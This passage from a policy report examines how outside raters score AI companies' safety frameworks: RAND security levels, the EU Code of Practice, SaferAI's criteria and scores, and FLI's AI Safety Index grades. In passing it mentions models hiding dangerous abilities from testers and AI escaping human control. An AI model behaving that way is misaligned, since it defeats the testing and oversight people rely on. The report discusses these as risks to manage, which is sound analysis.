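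### Anthropic's change of course

Anthropic had made a firmer promise in version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safety and security measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI explains that the February 2026 rewrite made some mitigations, including a RAND security level, depend on other companies matching them. One reason Anthropic gave was RAND's remark that the highest level was not yet possible, so the outside standard helped justify a weaker promise. Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, keeps the separate section of recommendations for the whole industry.

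Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic now promises unconditionally to reach a RAND level. Google DeepMind raised the level it recommends for misuse risks but can accept other security measures, while Anthropic made part of its commitment depend on what its competitors do.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's Code might have given an SL3 requirement some legal weight. An early sample framework from METR, apparently modelled on the Code's third draft, calls for security measures "meeting at least RAND SL3". The summary in METR (2025), an August 2025 version written after the final Code came out, calls only for robust security measures. Drafters probably removed the level late in the process, even though RAND was, according to Siméon Campos's talk *The EU Code of Practice*, among the participants.

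The final text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), requires each company that signs to define a "Security Goal" stating which attackers its measures should stop, rather than meet a RAND level. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. This resembles RAND's SL3, but the Code does not specify how capable the outside attackers are, so one company could plan for a major crime syndicate and another for a much weaker group.

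The Code also lists measures, some of which appear at different levels in RAND's benchmarks. For example, authentication for devices joining the network is an SL3 measure. Confidential computing, which protects weights while a model is running, and integrity tests for staff are SL4 measures. Companies may phase measures in as models become more capable, and may replace a listed measure with another that meets the same objective. They need not protect a model that is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

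In its report on each model, a company that signs the Code must tell a regulator, the EU's AI Office, how it meets its security goal and how far it follows relevant standards or guidance, "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report". It can meet the Code without naming a RAND level. The Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

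### Why the scale spread

In their early policies, AI companies said that more dangerous models would require stronger protection, and they often described that protection by the attackers it should stop. RAND found that they had not yet set out concrete plans for security measures. It designed its levels to fit those policies, so a company could add a RAND level to its framework without changing how the rest worked.

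A graded scale also let companies start modestly. A company could adopt SL2 for one capability and leave SL4 for another that no model had reached, whereas nobody could have met a single standard set at SL5. Naming the attacker made each level easier to understand. OpenAI's promise of "appropriate security controls", quoted earlier, is too vague for an outsider to compare with what the company does, but if a company aims to stop crime syndicates, outsiders at least know that a theft by one would be a failure.

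The companies' security teams had further reasons to use the benchmarks, which give them a list to check their systems against and a way to explain to managers what more money would buy. Companies also want to keep rivals from stealing models that are so expensive to train, so security, unlike a promise to pause, serves their commercial interests. It probably also helped that many of RAND's interviewees worked at these companies, although no one can separate that effect from the others using the reports.

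Later proposals have reused RAND's vocabulary. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five-level approach to the know-how behind AI systems, which is harder to protect because an employee can pass some of it on in a brief conversation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 draft, begins to turn the highest level into requirements for data centres. Nevo, RAND's lead author, calls for a national effort to reach that level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

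### Reaching a level and naming one

Outsiders can rarely tell which level a company has reached. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart gave her own estimate, apparently of where the companies stood on RAND's scale, because the information was "not publicly stated anywhere". Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since publishing details of a company's defences would help attackers. But it means a rater can credit a company for choosing a level without knowing whether the company has reached it. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, for example, gives Google DeepMind credit for its mapping to RAND's levels.

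The company also decides what reaching a level involves. Google DeepMind says it adopts RAND's goals and principles but not its benchmarks. RAND allowed some flexibility by calling the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and a good security team may well find a better measure than the one on the list. But the benchmarks are the part an auditor could most easily check. Without them, "SL3" describes the company's goal, and the company itself judges whether it has met that goal.

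Even a full set of measures would leave the remaining risk unclear. RAND defines SL3 as security that can "likely" stop the relevant attackers, but gives no probability. Campos found the same gap in METR's limits. RAND also warns that repeated attempts raise the overall risk. For example, if each attempted theft had a 5 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one of twenty independent attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Strong protection in one area also does not make up for a gap in another, RAND warns, so a company with nearly all the SL3 measures may still be easy to steal from.

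Nevo expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers more capable. If that happens, measures that stopped a criminal group in 2024 may not stop the same group later. A company that promised to meet SL3 would then have to keep strengthening its defences, but if it promised only to adopt the measures listed in 2024, it could keep that promise and still fall below SL3.

Independent reviewers could address part of this problem if companies gave them confidential access. The European Code moves in that direction. It requires outside security reviews where a company's own expertise is inadequate, and it gives the AI Office access to model reports, redacted only where national security law requires it. Civil society raters do not get the same access.

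## SaferAI's ratings of company safety frameworks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that Siméon Campos founded, rates companies using only public documents. It published its first ratings on 2 October 2024. Campos said their purpose was to develop a clear standard for how AI companies handle risk, as Chow (2024) reported in TIME. A second round came out in July 2025 and a longer study of twelve companies in December 2025. The ratings build on Campos's 2023 objection to METR's proposal. They test whether a company says how much risk it will accept and then shows that its safeguards keep the risk below that level.

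### Why the measure comes from other industries

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues argue that safety-critical industries have refined risk management over decades, and that AI developers have applied few of its principles. They divide risk management into four parts: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating (reducing) them, and governing the whole process. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues turn these parts into 65 criteria that adapt practices from nuclear power, aviation and finance.

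SaferAI's criteria borrow risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors from banking, nuclear power and aviation, where they have a long history. The criteria for studying how a harm could occur mention fault trees and event trees, diagrams that engineers use to trace how failures combine into an accident.

For SaferAI's ratings, Stelling and colleagues used older industries as the standard rather than the best AI companies, because regulators, investors and civil society may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous businesses. Also, nuclear practice doesn't change when an AI company drops a promise, while common practice among AI companies can. The drawback is that nearly every company scores badly, and a company with a bad score may have neglected a known method or may have had no method to use, because none exists yet. Stelling and colleagues call their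 standard aspirational and say that the low scores may be natural in so young a field.

The comparison with older industries is also imperfect, since those industries improved their safety largely by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues note that some AI harms could be irreversible, that capabilities can improve suddenly, and that a model might hide a dangerous ability from its testers. They conclude that AI companies may need more foresight than airlines or nuclear operators did. But the lack of past accidents also leaves AI companies with less data for the calculations those industries make. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists, for each step of risk management, the difficulties that frontier AI introduces and the problems that remain open.

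### Sixty-five criteria and 780 judgements

Each of the four dimensions counts for a quarter of the total, although they contain different numbers of criteria.

| Dimension | Criteria | What a framework should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 9 | The known risks, a search for unknown ones, and step-by-step accounts of how each could lead to harm |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 15 | A risk tolerance, measurable tripwires, measurable targets for safeguards, and a pause if the company misses the targets |
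| Risk treatment | 21 | Safeguards specified in advance, evidence that they work, and continued monitoring |
| Risk governance | 20 | Clear responsibility for decisions, people who can challenge them, audits, board oversight and openness |

The second dimension contains most of what Campos found missing in 2023. The company first sets a risk tolerance, such as less than a 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. It then chooses a "key risk indicator", a measurable sign of danger such as a test score, and sets a threshold on it as the tripwire. It pairs the tripwire with a threshold on a "key control indicator", which measures how well the safeguards work. This second threshold might be that fewer than 1 percent of attempts to trick the model past the safeguards succeed, or, in the earlier made-up example of weapons attacks, that the safeguards stop 98 percent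 of attempts. The company must justify the pair by showing that safeguards meeting the second threshold keep the remaining risk below the tolerance.

On each criterion, a company scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A score of 0 means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 50 means it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100 means the coverage is exemplary. The scores are closer together at the ends of the scale, partly because distinguishing no mention from a token mention requires more precision than distinguishing two middling answers. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". On a few criteria, a company with strong outside verification can get full marks without detailed evidence of its own.

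One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency across companies. Rating twelve companies on 65 criteria required 780 judgements. SaferAI published each judgement with quotations from the company's framework, SaferAI's reasoning and a suggested improvement. These total more than 100,000 words, or about 130 per judgement. A company that disputes a score can point to the sentence it thinks SaferAI misread.

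This detail is the main advance on the grading rubric that GovAI researchers proposed in 2024. According to Stelling and colleagues, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung suggested seven criteria with grades from A to F but did not apply them to any company. Stelling and colleagues think that broad qualities such as "robustness" are important but that they leave open what a company should do.

SaferAI's first rating system was simpler than its later one. Companies needed a grade above 4 out of 5 for "strong" risk management, and all were far from it, according to its post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. The 2024 ratings also drew on every public document, including research papers and the reports that companies publish with their models. SaferAI later rated only the frameworks, reasoning that a framework is a formal commitment while a paper may describe a one-off experiment, and that counting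 everything could favour large companies that publish more. A drop in a company's score after 2024 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its practices got worse.

### One score worked by hand

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which runs its own AI Safety Index, published scores for five companies on criteria that match SaferAI's, including "setting a risk tolerance".

| Part of the item | Weight | xAI | Anthropic |
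|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance described at least in words | One third of 80% | 90% | 25% |
| Tolerance stated at least partly in numbers, with probabilities | One third of 80% | 75% | 0% |
| Tolerance stated fully as probability times severity | One third of 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Process for setting it, such as public consultation | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| **Score for the item** | | **57%** | **7%** |

xAI's first three marks average (90 + 75 + 50) ÷ 3, or about 72 percent. (The sheet prints 71, apparently because it uses 33 percent for each third.) Those marks carry 80 percent of the weight and the missing process carries the rest, so the score is 0.8 × 72 + 0.2 × 0, or about 57 percent. For Anthropic the average is about 8 percent and the score 7.

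xAI had the best mark of the five companies on this item by a wide margin, with Meta second at 24 percent. But the item is only 35 percent of its dimension, and on the other 65 percent xAI came last with 18 percent. Its score for the whole dimension was therefore about 0.35 × 57 + 0.65 × 18, or roughly 32 percent (the sheet has 31), not far above Anthropic's 26. Since the dimension is a quarter of the total, xAI's 50-point lead over Anthropic on risk tolerance was worth only 50 × 0.35 × 0.25, or 4.4 points overall. Anthropic more than made up the difference elsewhere. SaferAI's July 2025 ratings gave it 35 percent overall and xAI 18.

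xAI's lead didn't last. In the later study its three marks are 50, 0 and 0, which bring the item down to 13 percent. Part of the explanation may be that xAI had replaced its draft framework with a final version in August. The criteria had also become stricter. In July a company needed a tolerance for "most" risks, and in the study it needs one for "all", while xAI has none for loss of control, the danger that an AI system escapes human direction.

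OpenAI's marks suggest that the stricter criteria, or stricter markers, lowered scores. Its April 2025 framework appears to be the same in both editions, yet its score for risk analysis and evaluation fell from 34 to 28 percent, and its mark for describing tripwires in words fell from 90 to 50. Stelling and colleagues say they keep the method fixed so that readers can follow a company over time, but these changes make that difficult, at least between July 2025 and the later study.

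### The twelve companies

The figures below come from the 2026 revision of the December study. "Ceiling" means the peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it matched the best mark any company earned on each criterion.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
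| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
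| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Ceiling | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |
| Gap, in points | 36 | 55 | 33 | 31 | 22 |

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on searching for risks not yet identified, and the other three scored 10 percent or less. OpenAI's first framework promised a dedicated workstream for this, so a large developer once thought it feasible. The best practices in this dimension include xAI's five-step outline of how someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, and Meta's scenarios for the catastrophes it wants to prevent.

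No company states its risk tolerance as a probability and severity of harm, which was Campos's central demand. None sets a numerical target for its safeguards against misuse either. Without these, the pairs of thresholds rest on each company's own view that they are adequate.

In risk treatment, the companies' scores differ most on security. Amazon scored 74 percent after describing its measures over nearly three pages, including its encryption standards, while xAI scored zero for saying that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Companies score much lower on measures against loss of control, with a median of 6 percent, and mostly describe research they intend to do. No company promises to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

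The companies fall furthest short of one another's best practice in governance. Only Anthropic describes an executive risk officer in any detail, but Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether that officer makes decisions or challenges them. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. OpenAI and Naver did much better than the rest on board oversight because each gives its board, or a board committee, the power to make final decisions about risk.

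Some of these scores are out of date. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026 with a version that drops the promise to pause unilaterally. Google DeepMind's is for the version before its April 2026 update. Stelling and colleagues lower a company's score when it weakens its wording, as they did for xAI and Google DeepMind during the study.

### What the peer ceiling proves

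SaferAI calculates the ceiling by taking the highest mark any company earned on each criterion and applying the usual weights. This hypothetical company would have Anthropic's testing schedule, Amazon's security measures, OpenAI's safety advisory group and G42's risk committee. It would score 54 percent, three times the median.

Each of these practices has been promised in writing by at least one AI company. That is a good answer to a company that says such a promise is premature or that no AI developer could make it. For example, if Meta argued that it can't commit to annual outside audits, it would have to explain why G42 could.

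But a written promise doesn't show that the practice exists or works. The ceiling also doesn't show that one company could adopt all the practices together, since they take money and staff time and some may suit only certain businesses. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark went to a company outside the five that SaferAI counts as leading in model capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

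If marks contain some error, the highest of twelve also tends to be too generous. Rating a thirteenth company could raise the highest mark even if no company improved, but could never lower it.

SaferAI discloses in the study that it helped write G42's framework, which came third. G42 alone has the top mark for its management risk committee, external audits and security targets. Without G42 the ceiling would drop by only about one and a half points, most of that from the committee, so the case for feasibility doesn't depend on SaferAI's own work. G42's rank is more open to doubt, because SaferAI used its own criteria to score a document it had helped write.

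The gaps between median and ceiling suggest which improvements could come soonest. In governance, companies could copy methods that other industries and some of their competitors already use. In risk analysis and evaluation, even the ceiling is only 39 percent, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet. The ceiling doesn't show how a company could score above it, or whether the remaining 46 points of SaferAI's standard are achievable.

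### How much depends on the weights

SaferAI sets the weights by its own judgment of what is important. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total, but identification has nine criteria and treatment has 21, so a criterion counts on average for 2.8 percent of the total in identification and 1.2 percent in treatment.

The order at the top depends on the equal weighting of the four dimensions. Anthropic leads because of its governance score. If governance counted for less than about 19 percent instead of 25, with the other three dimensions sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would come first. Without governance, G42 would fall from third to fifth. But OpenAI outscores Meta, Google DeepMind and all seven companies below them in every dimension, so no reweighting could put any of those companies ahead of it.

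The weights within a dimension also affect the overall score. The promise to stop development when safeguards are inadequate, perhaps the most consequential in any framework, counts for 3.25 percent of the total (0.25 × 0.65 × 0.20). Anthropic scored 50 percent on it under version 2.2. A zero would have lowered its overall score by only 1.6 points, though that is slightly more than its lead over OpenAI.

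An average also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, which RAND warned against in security. The warning may apply to all of risk management, since managers at a company with excellent reporting lines but no tripwires would be well informed without knowing when to act. Requiring a minimum score on the most important criteria would prevent this, but SaferAI's totals include no such requirement.

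Some individual marks are debatable even given the stated reasons. xAI got zero on the criterion for a partly numerical risk tolerance, although its framework names a threshold of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. On the same criterion, OpenAI got 10 percent for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Meta got 10 percent for little more than a hope that the science of quantifying risk will improve. xAI's zero may reflect its lack of a tolerance for loss of control. On pausing, xAI and OpenAI both got 50 percent, although OpenAI commits to halting development at its Critical level and xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". This seems inconsistent with the rule that "may" earns less than "will".

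SaferAI answers such complaints by saying that several people checked every score and that it has published its reasoning, so readers can reach their own conclusions. Publishing the reasoning is more useful than the checks, because all the scorers worked at SaferAI and probably shared many of its assumptions.

### Good wording and good conduct

Stelling and colleagues concede that they score whether a framework describes a process and can't tell whether the process is good. A company could score well for clear thresholds but set them so high that a dangerous model would never reach them. It could promise outside audits but choose weak auditors. It could also break its word. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them.

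SaferAI's scores can also understate what a company does. OpenAI scored zero for test frequency because its framework doesn't commit to a schedule, however often its staff may run the tests. Google DeepMind got 50 percent for quantitative security targets because it cites RAND's security levels, even though those levels have no probabilities attached. Ratings based on a wider range of evidence, such as research and model reports, place Google DeepMind well above Meta, whereas SaferAI puts Meta a point ahead.

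SaferAI replies that it chose practices that companies should document publicly. A low score therefore means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a fair defence of grading documents, but it doesn't support the conclusions that press reports tend to draw about what companies do. When SaferAI released its July 2025 ratings, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that companies were nowhere near having strong risk management "practices", although the ratings covered only their frameworks.

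Replacing "may" with "will" raises a company's legal exposure as well as its score, because California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues answer that this exposure is the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. I think this is right about promises a company can keep, but less convincing about promises it expects to abandon under pressure, which earn full marks until it abandons them. GovAI considers honesty about constraints better than a commitment the company won't follow, and in some cases that honesty would require the wording that SaferAI marks down.

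Companies also have an argument for flexible wording. Karnofsky, defending Anthropic's 2026 revision, argued that rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors have weaker safeguards. Neither was replying to SaferAI, but both would object to losing marks for discretion. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility makes sense if a framework is mainly a tool for a company to learn to manage risk. But they argue that vague wording defeats the purpose if the framework is meant to let outsiders hold the company to account.

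Laws increasingly rely on frameworks for accountability, which strengthens SaferAI's side of this argument. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble parts of the European Code of Practice, and suggest that mapping the two could make the ratings useful to companies trying to comply. But a regulator could ask for internal records showing whether a company kept its promises, while SaferAI has only the text of the frameworks. The best it can do from outside is get companies to write promises specific enough that breaking one would be noticeable.

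## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. Its latest report, *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers not only the text of companies' safety frameworks but also the tests they ran on their current models, harm their products have reportedly done, their legal structure, their lobbying and their plans for AI that outperforms people. The method also differs from SaferAI's. FLI collects the evidence, and a panel of outside experts reads it and awards letter grades without fixed weights for individual criteria.

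### Four editions

In the first edition, from late 2024, FLI's panel graded six companies. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) got D+ or lower, and Meta failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article reproduced in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. FLI's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, said the purpose was "not to shame anybody".

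The web edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) dates that first report to November 2024 and the next two to July and December 2025. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, is the fourth and most recent. By then the panel was grading nine companies, and the best grade had risen only from C to C+.

### From leaderboard to letter grade

FLI chose the companies for 2026 mainly from Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, as it stood on 11 April. It also checked that each company was still investing in frontier models and included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek stayed in for one more edition although it had no top-ten model on that date. The French developer Mistral was new, probably because of the regional rule. FLI lists Mistral's last place among its key findings and contrasts it with the EU's leadership in regulation,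 but one company's rank is weak evidence about Europe as a whole. The index omits Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA, all of which SaferAI rates.

The panel judges each company on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, rewards for reporting flaws |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety tests, user privacy, serious incidents, military use |
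| Safety frameworks | 4 | The four dimensions that SaferAI uses |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people, monitoring of models inside the company, safety research |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure and protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about how models should behave, voluntary commitments, incident reports, positions on regulation |

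FLI kept all 35 indicators from Winter 2025 and added two to the current harms domain, on serious incidents and military use. The new indicators can change a company's grade in that domain even if the company has done nothing differently.

FLI's staff gather the evidence, mostly from public documents, and arrange it in grading sheets. For biological and chemical risks, for example, the entry on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 gives the company's conclusion, its reasons and its tests. In one test, nine biologists and two chemists probed the model for weapons advice. The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral read "Not Mentioned". The sheets give reviewers information that SaferAI's method excludes, and FLI's panel ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment partly because the company had run a broad range of tests.

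The sheets also quote the European Code of Practice and state laws in California, New York and Illinois as background. A separate part explains Chinese rules, since Chinese companies publish few voluntary commitments. The reason may be that their government expects them to follow official standards and even draft laws. FLI doesn't tell reviewers how much credit to give for this.

In April FLI also sent the companies a survey of 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. The 2026 version includes questions about the financial and governance ties between a company and the outsiders who test its models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered.

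FLI can't verify what companies publish or tell it, and it assumes that official reports are truthful. The index also leaves out how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. A company could in principle earn a good grade even if its security were at the bottom of RAND's scale.

Seven reviewers received the sheets on 3 June 2026, the cut-off date for evidence:

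- David Krueger, University of Montreal
- Sharon Li, University of Wisconsin-Madison
- Tegan Maharaj, HEC Montréal
- Sneha Revanur, president of the youth-led campaign group Encode
- Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley
- Robert Trager, University of Oxford and GovAI
- Yi Zeng, Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance

Reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise. They graded each company against written descriptions of an A, B, C, D and F, not against the other companies. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain grades, so each domain counts for a sixth of the overall grade.

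Within a domain, reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. An expert can mark a company down heavily for one grave failing, whereas SaferAI's fixed weights would limit the effect of that failing. But nobody outside the panel can recalculate a grade or identify the indicator responsible for it, and two reviewers may disagree about a company only because they weigh the same facts differently.

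### A plan for controlling superintelligence

FLI demands most in the existential safety domain. It says that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address this subject. The European Code and the state laws mostly concern the models companies have now or will soon release. FLI asks about later systems that could match or exceed human abilities, which several of the companies expect to build within two to five years. It wants each company to have:

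- a detailed research agenda that is highly likely to solve the problem of controlling such systems
- the ability to detect a system with harmful goals and reliably keep it under human control
- clear criteria for halting development or deployment
- cyber defences that can resist terrorists and well-resourced states before critically dangerous systems exist
- protocols that would stop insiders from using such a system to seize political power
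- a plan to prevent extreme concentration of power, and to share the benefits if AI causes mass unemployment

To earn an A, a company also needs "quantitative safeguards". The grading sheet has a column for numerical limits on the risk that control fails, and FLI found no public plan from any of the nine companies. This requirement extends Campos's demand for a stated level of acceptable risk to control failure, where a number is hardest to produce.

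A strategy earns a B if its technical methods are "likely to prevent catastrophic risks". Nobody has yet shown how to control a system more capable than its makers, so companies may not yet be able to earn even a B. Unlike SaferAI, FLI cannot cite an older industry as a precedent. Its best argument comes from the companies' own forecasts, since a company that expects to build superintelligence within five years can hardly call planning for it premature.

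An F is for companies with no credible strategy, and its description adds that such a company "lacks safeguards or increases catastrophic-risk exposure". Reviewers who believe that any attempt to build superintelligence increases catastrophic risk could read this as a reason to fail every company that tries, however good its plan. The scale therefore lets reviewers grade a company's goal as well as its preparations.

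The other three indicators in the domain cover work that companies already do. FLI counted publications since 2023 that could help avert large-scale risks and found 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta, four from Alibaba Cloud and none from the rest. It also describes how OpenAI uses a model to monitor the coding agents its staff use. The panel found no explicit safety strategy at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and graded them above the others only for their research and support for outside researchers.

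Some reviewers doubted the research itself. One argued that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". A company that has invested heavily in interpretability could fairly answer that it must detect a problem before it can prevent one. Grades in this domain therefore seem to depend partly on unsettled scientific questions.

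FLI's other domains also sometimes go beyond legal duties. One indicator is whether a company runs controlled trials to measure how much a model helps people cause harm. The European Code lists such trials as one possible method, and the state laws require companies to report on their risk assessments without prescribing trials. The panel found that no company had run one on the flagship model being graded, though the sheet lists preliminary results from an outside laboratory under Google DeepMind, apparently from a report on an earlier model. Another indicator covers companies' positions on AI safety laws, so a company that lobbies against a bill can lose marks even if it obeys every current law.

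### The Summer 2026 results

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
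| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The order of the top three does not depend much on FLI's equal weighting of the domains. Anthropic leads in every domain except risk assessment, where it has the same letter grade as OpenAI, and Google DeepMind's grades are never better than OpenAI's. The order lower down is less secure. Meta's grade for current harms is worse than Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's, partly because reviewers considered a $375 million jury finding over child safety. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are practically tied.

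xAI failed in current harms after reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexual images of minors. In the same domain, one reviewer criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", yet the company still received the highest grade. Good results on safety tests and firm limits on domestic surveillance counted in its favour. FLI concedes that its evidence probably understates the harm AI is doing, because effects on education or on people's independence of thought are hard to measure and attribute.

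Overall scores for the previous round come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The last column below shows the grade each company would have received in 2026 if FLI had rounded scores to the nearest letter.

| Company | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Change | Average of its six letters, 2026 | Published grade, 2026 | Nearest letter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
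| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | -0.01 | 2.55 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | -0.03 | 2.10 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | -0.07 | 1.95 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | 1.05 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | -0.24 | 0.57 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | -0.11 | 0.68 | D- | D |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | -0.52 | 0.45 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | -0.55 | 0.23 | F | D- |
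| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | | 0.12 | F | F |

Only Meta's score rose, and reviewers credited it with running more tests and engaging more seriously with severe risks. FLI's key findings mention xAI's fall from fourth to seventh, but DeepSeek lost slightly more points while dropping just one place. Alibaba Cloud climbed from eighth to sixth even though its score fell, because the scores of xAI and DeepSeek fell further.

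Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that leading companies, including Anthropic and Meta, had weakened their promises to pause. Both still received better grades for their safety frameworks than in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), with Anthropic rising from C+ to B- and Meta from D+ to C-.

One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the panel judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, with outside reviews and a named officer responsible for it. The written scale for this domain covers thresholds, mitigations, governance and documentation but not pausing, so a company could drop its promise to pause and still fit the description of an A. FLI recommends that Anthropic restore the promise, but readers who look only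 at the letter grade will see an improvement.

### What the letters hide

FLI converts grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where a B is 3.0, a B- is 2.7 and a C+ is 2.3. Anthropic's six domain grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3. Their average is 2.55, but the published score is 2.66. FLI averages the domain scores before turning them into letters, so each letter is less precise than the score behind it.

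Each of the nine companies has a published score between 0.06 and 0.31 points higher than the average of its letter grades. If FLI rounded to the nearest letter, some scores would probably be above the average and others below it. FLI therefore seems to round down, so that a company gets a B- only when it reaches 2.7. The overall grades in both editions also fit this rule.

Rounding the same scores to the nearest letter would raise six of the nine grades by one step and change FLI's headline findings. Anthropic would have a B-, so FLI could not have written that no company scored above a C+. Only Mistral would fail, whereas FLI reported three failures, one each from the United States, China and Europe.

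A very small drop in score can lower a company's grade. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The results table gives it a C, with an arrow marking the decline, but the report's text gives it a C+. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them marked OpenAI a full letter lower than before, its overall score would fall by 1 ÷ 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.03, the same as the actual decline. The panel also gained a new member between the two editions, so the lower grade is very weak evidence about OpenAI's safety practices. xAI's loss of half a point is harder to attribute to such differences in grading.

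The text and table also differ on existential safety. FLI writes that no company exceeds a C-, but the highest grade in the table is a D+. A score of 1.6 could explain this, since it rounds down to a D+ but is nearest to a C-. However, FLI can't have used the nearest letter throughout the text, because it gives Anthropic a C+ for 2.66, which is nearer to a B-. The numerical scores are therefore a better basis for comparing editions.

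### FLI's interest in the outcome

FLI wants governments to regulate AI. When it released the Winter 2025 edition, Tegmark complained that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants" and that they lobbied against binding standards, The American Bazaar reported. Low grades help the case for regulation, so FLI has an interest in the results, though a different one from the commercial interest that makes companies poor judges of themselves.

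Some reviewers are also campaigners. Revanur's organisation lobbies for AI regulation, and Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. FLI says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, which presumably means ties to the companies. It would be hard to find seven AI safety experts with no opinion about regulation, and most members of this panel are university researchers. But no one on the panel represents the view that fears about superintelligence are exaggerated, which at least one of the graded companies holds.

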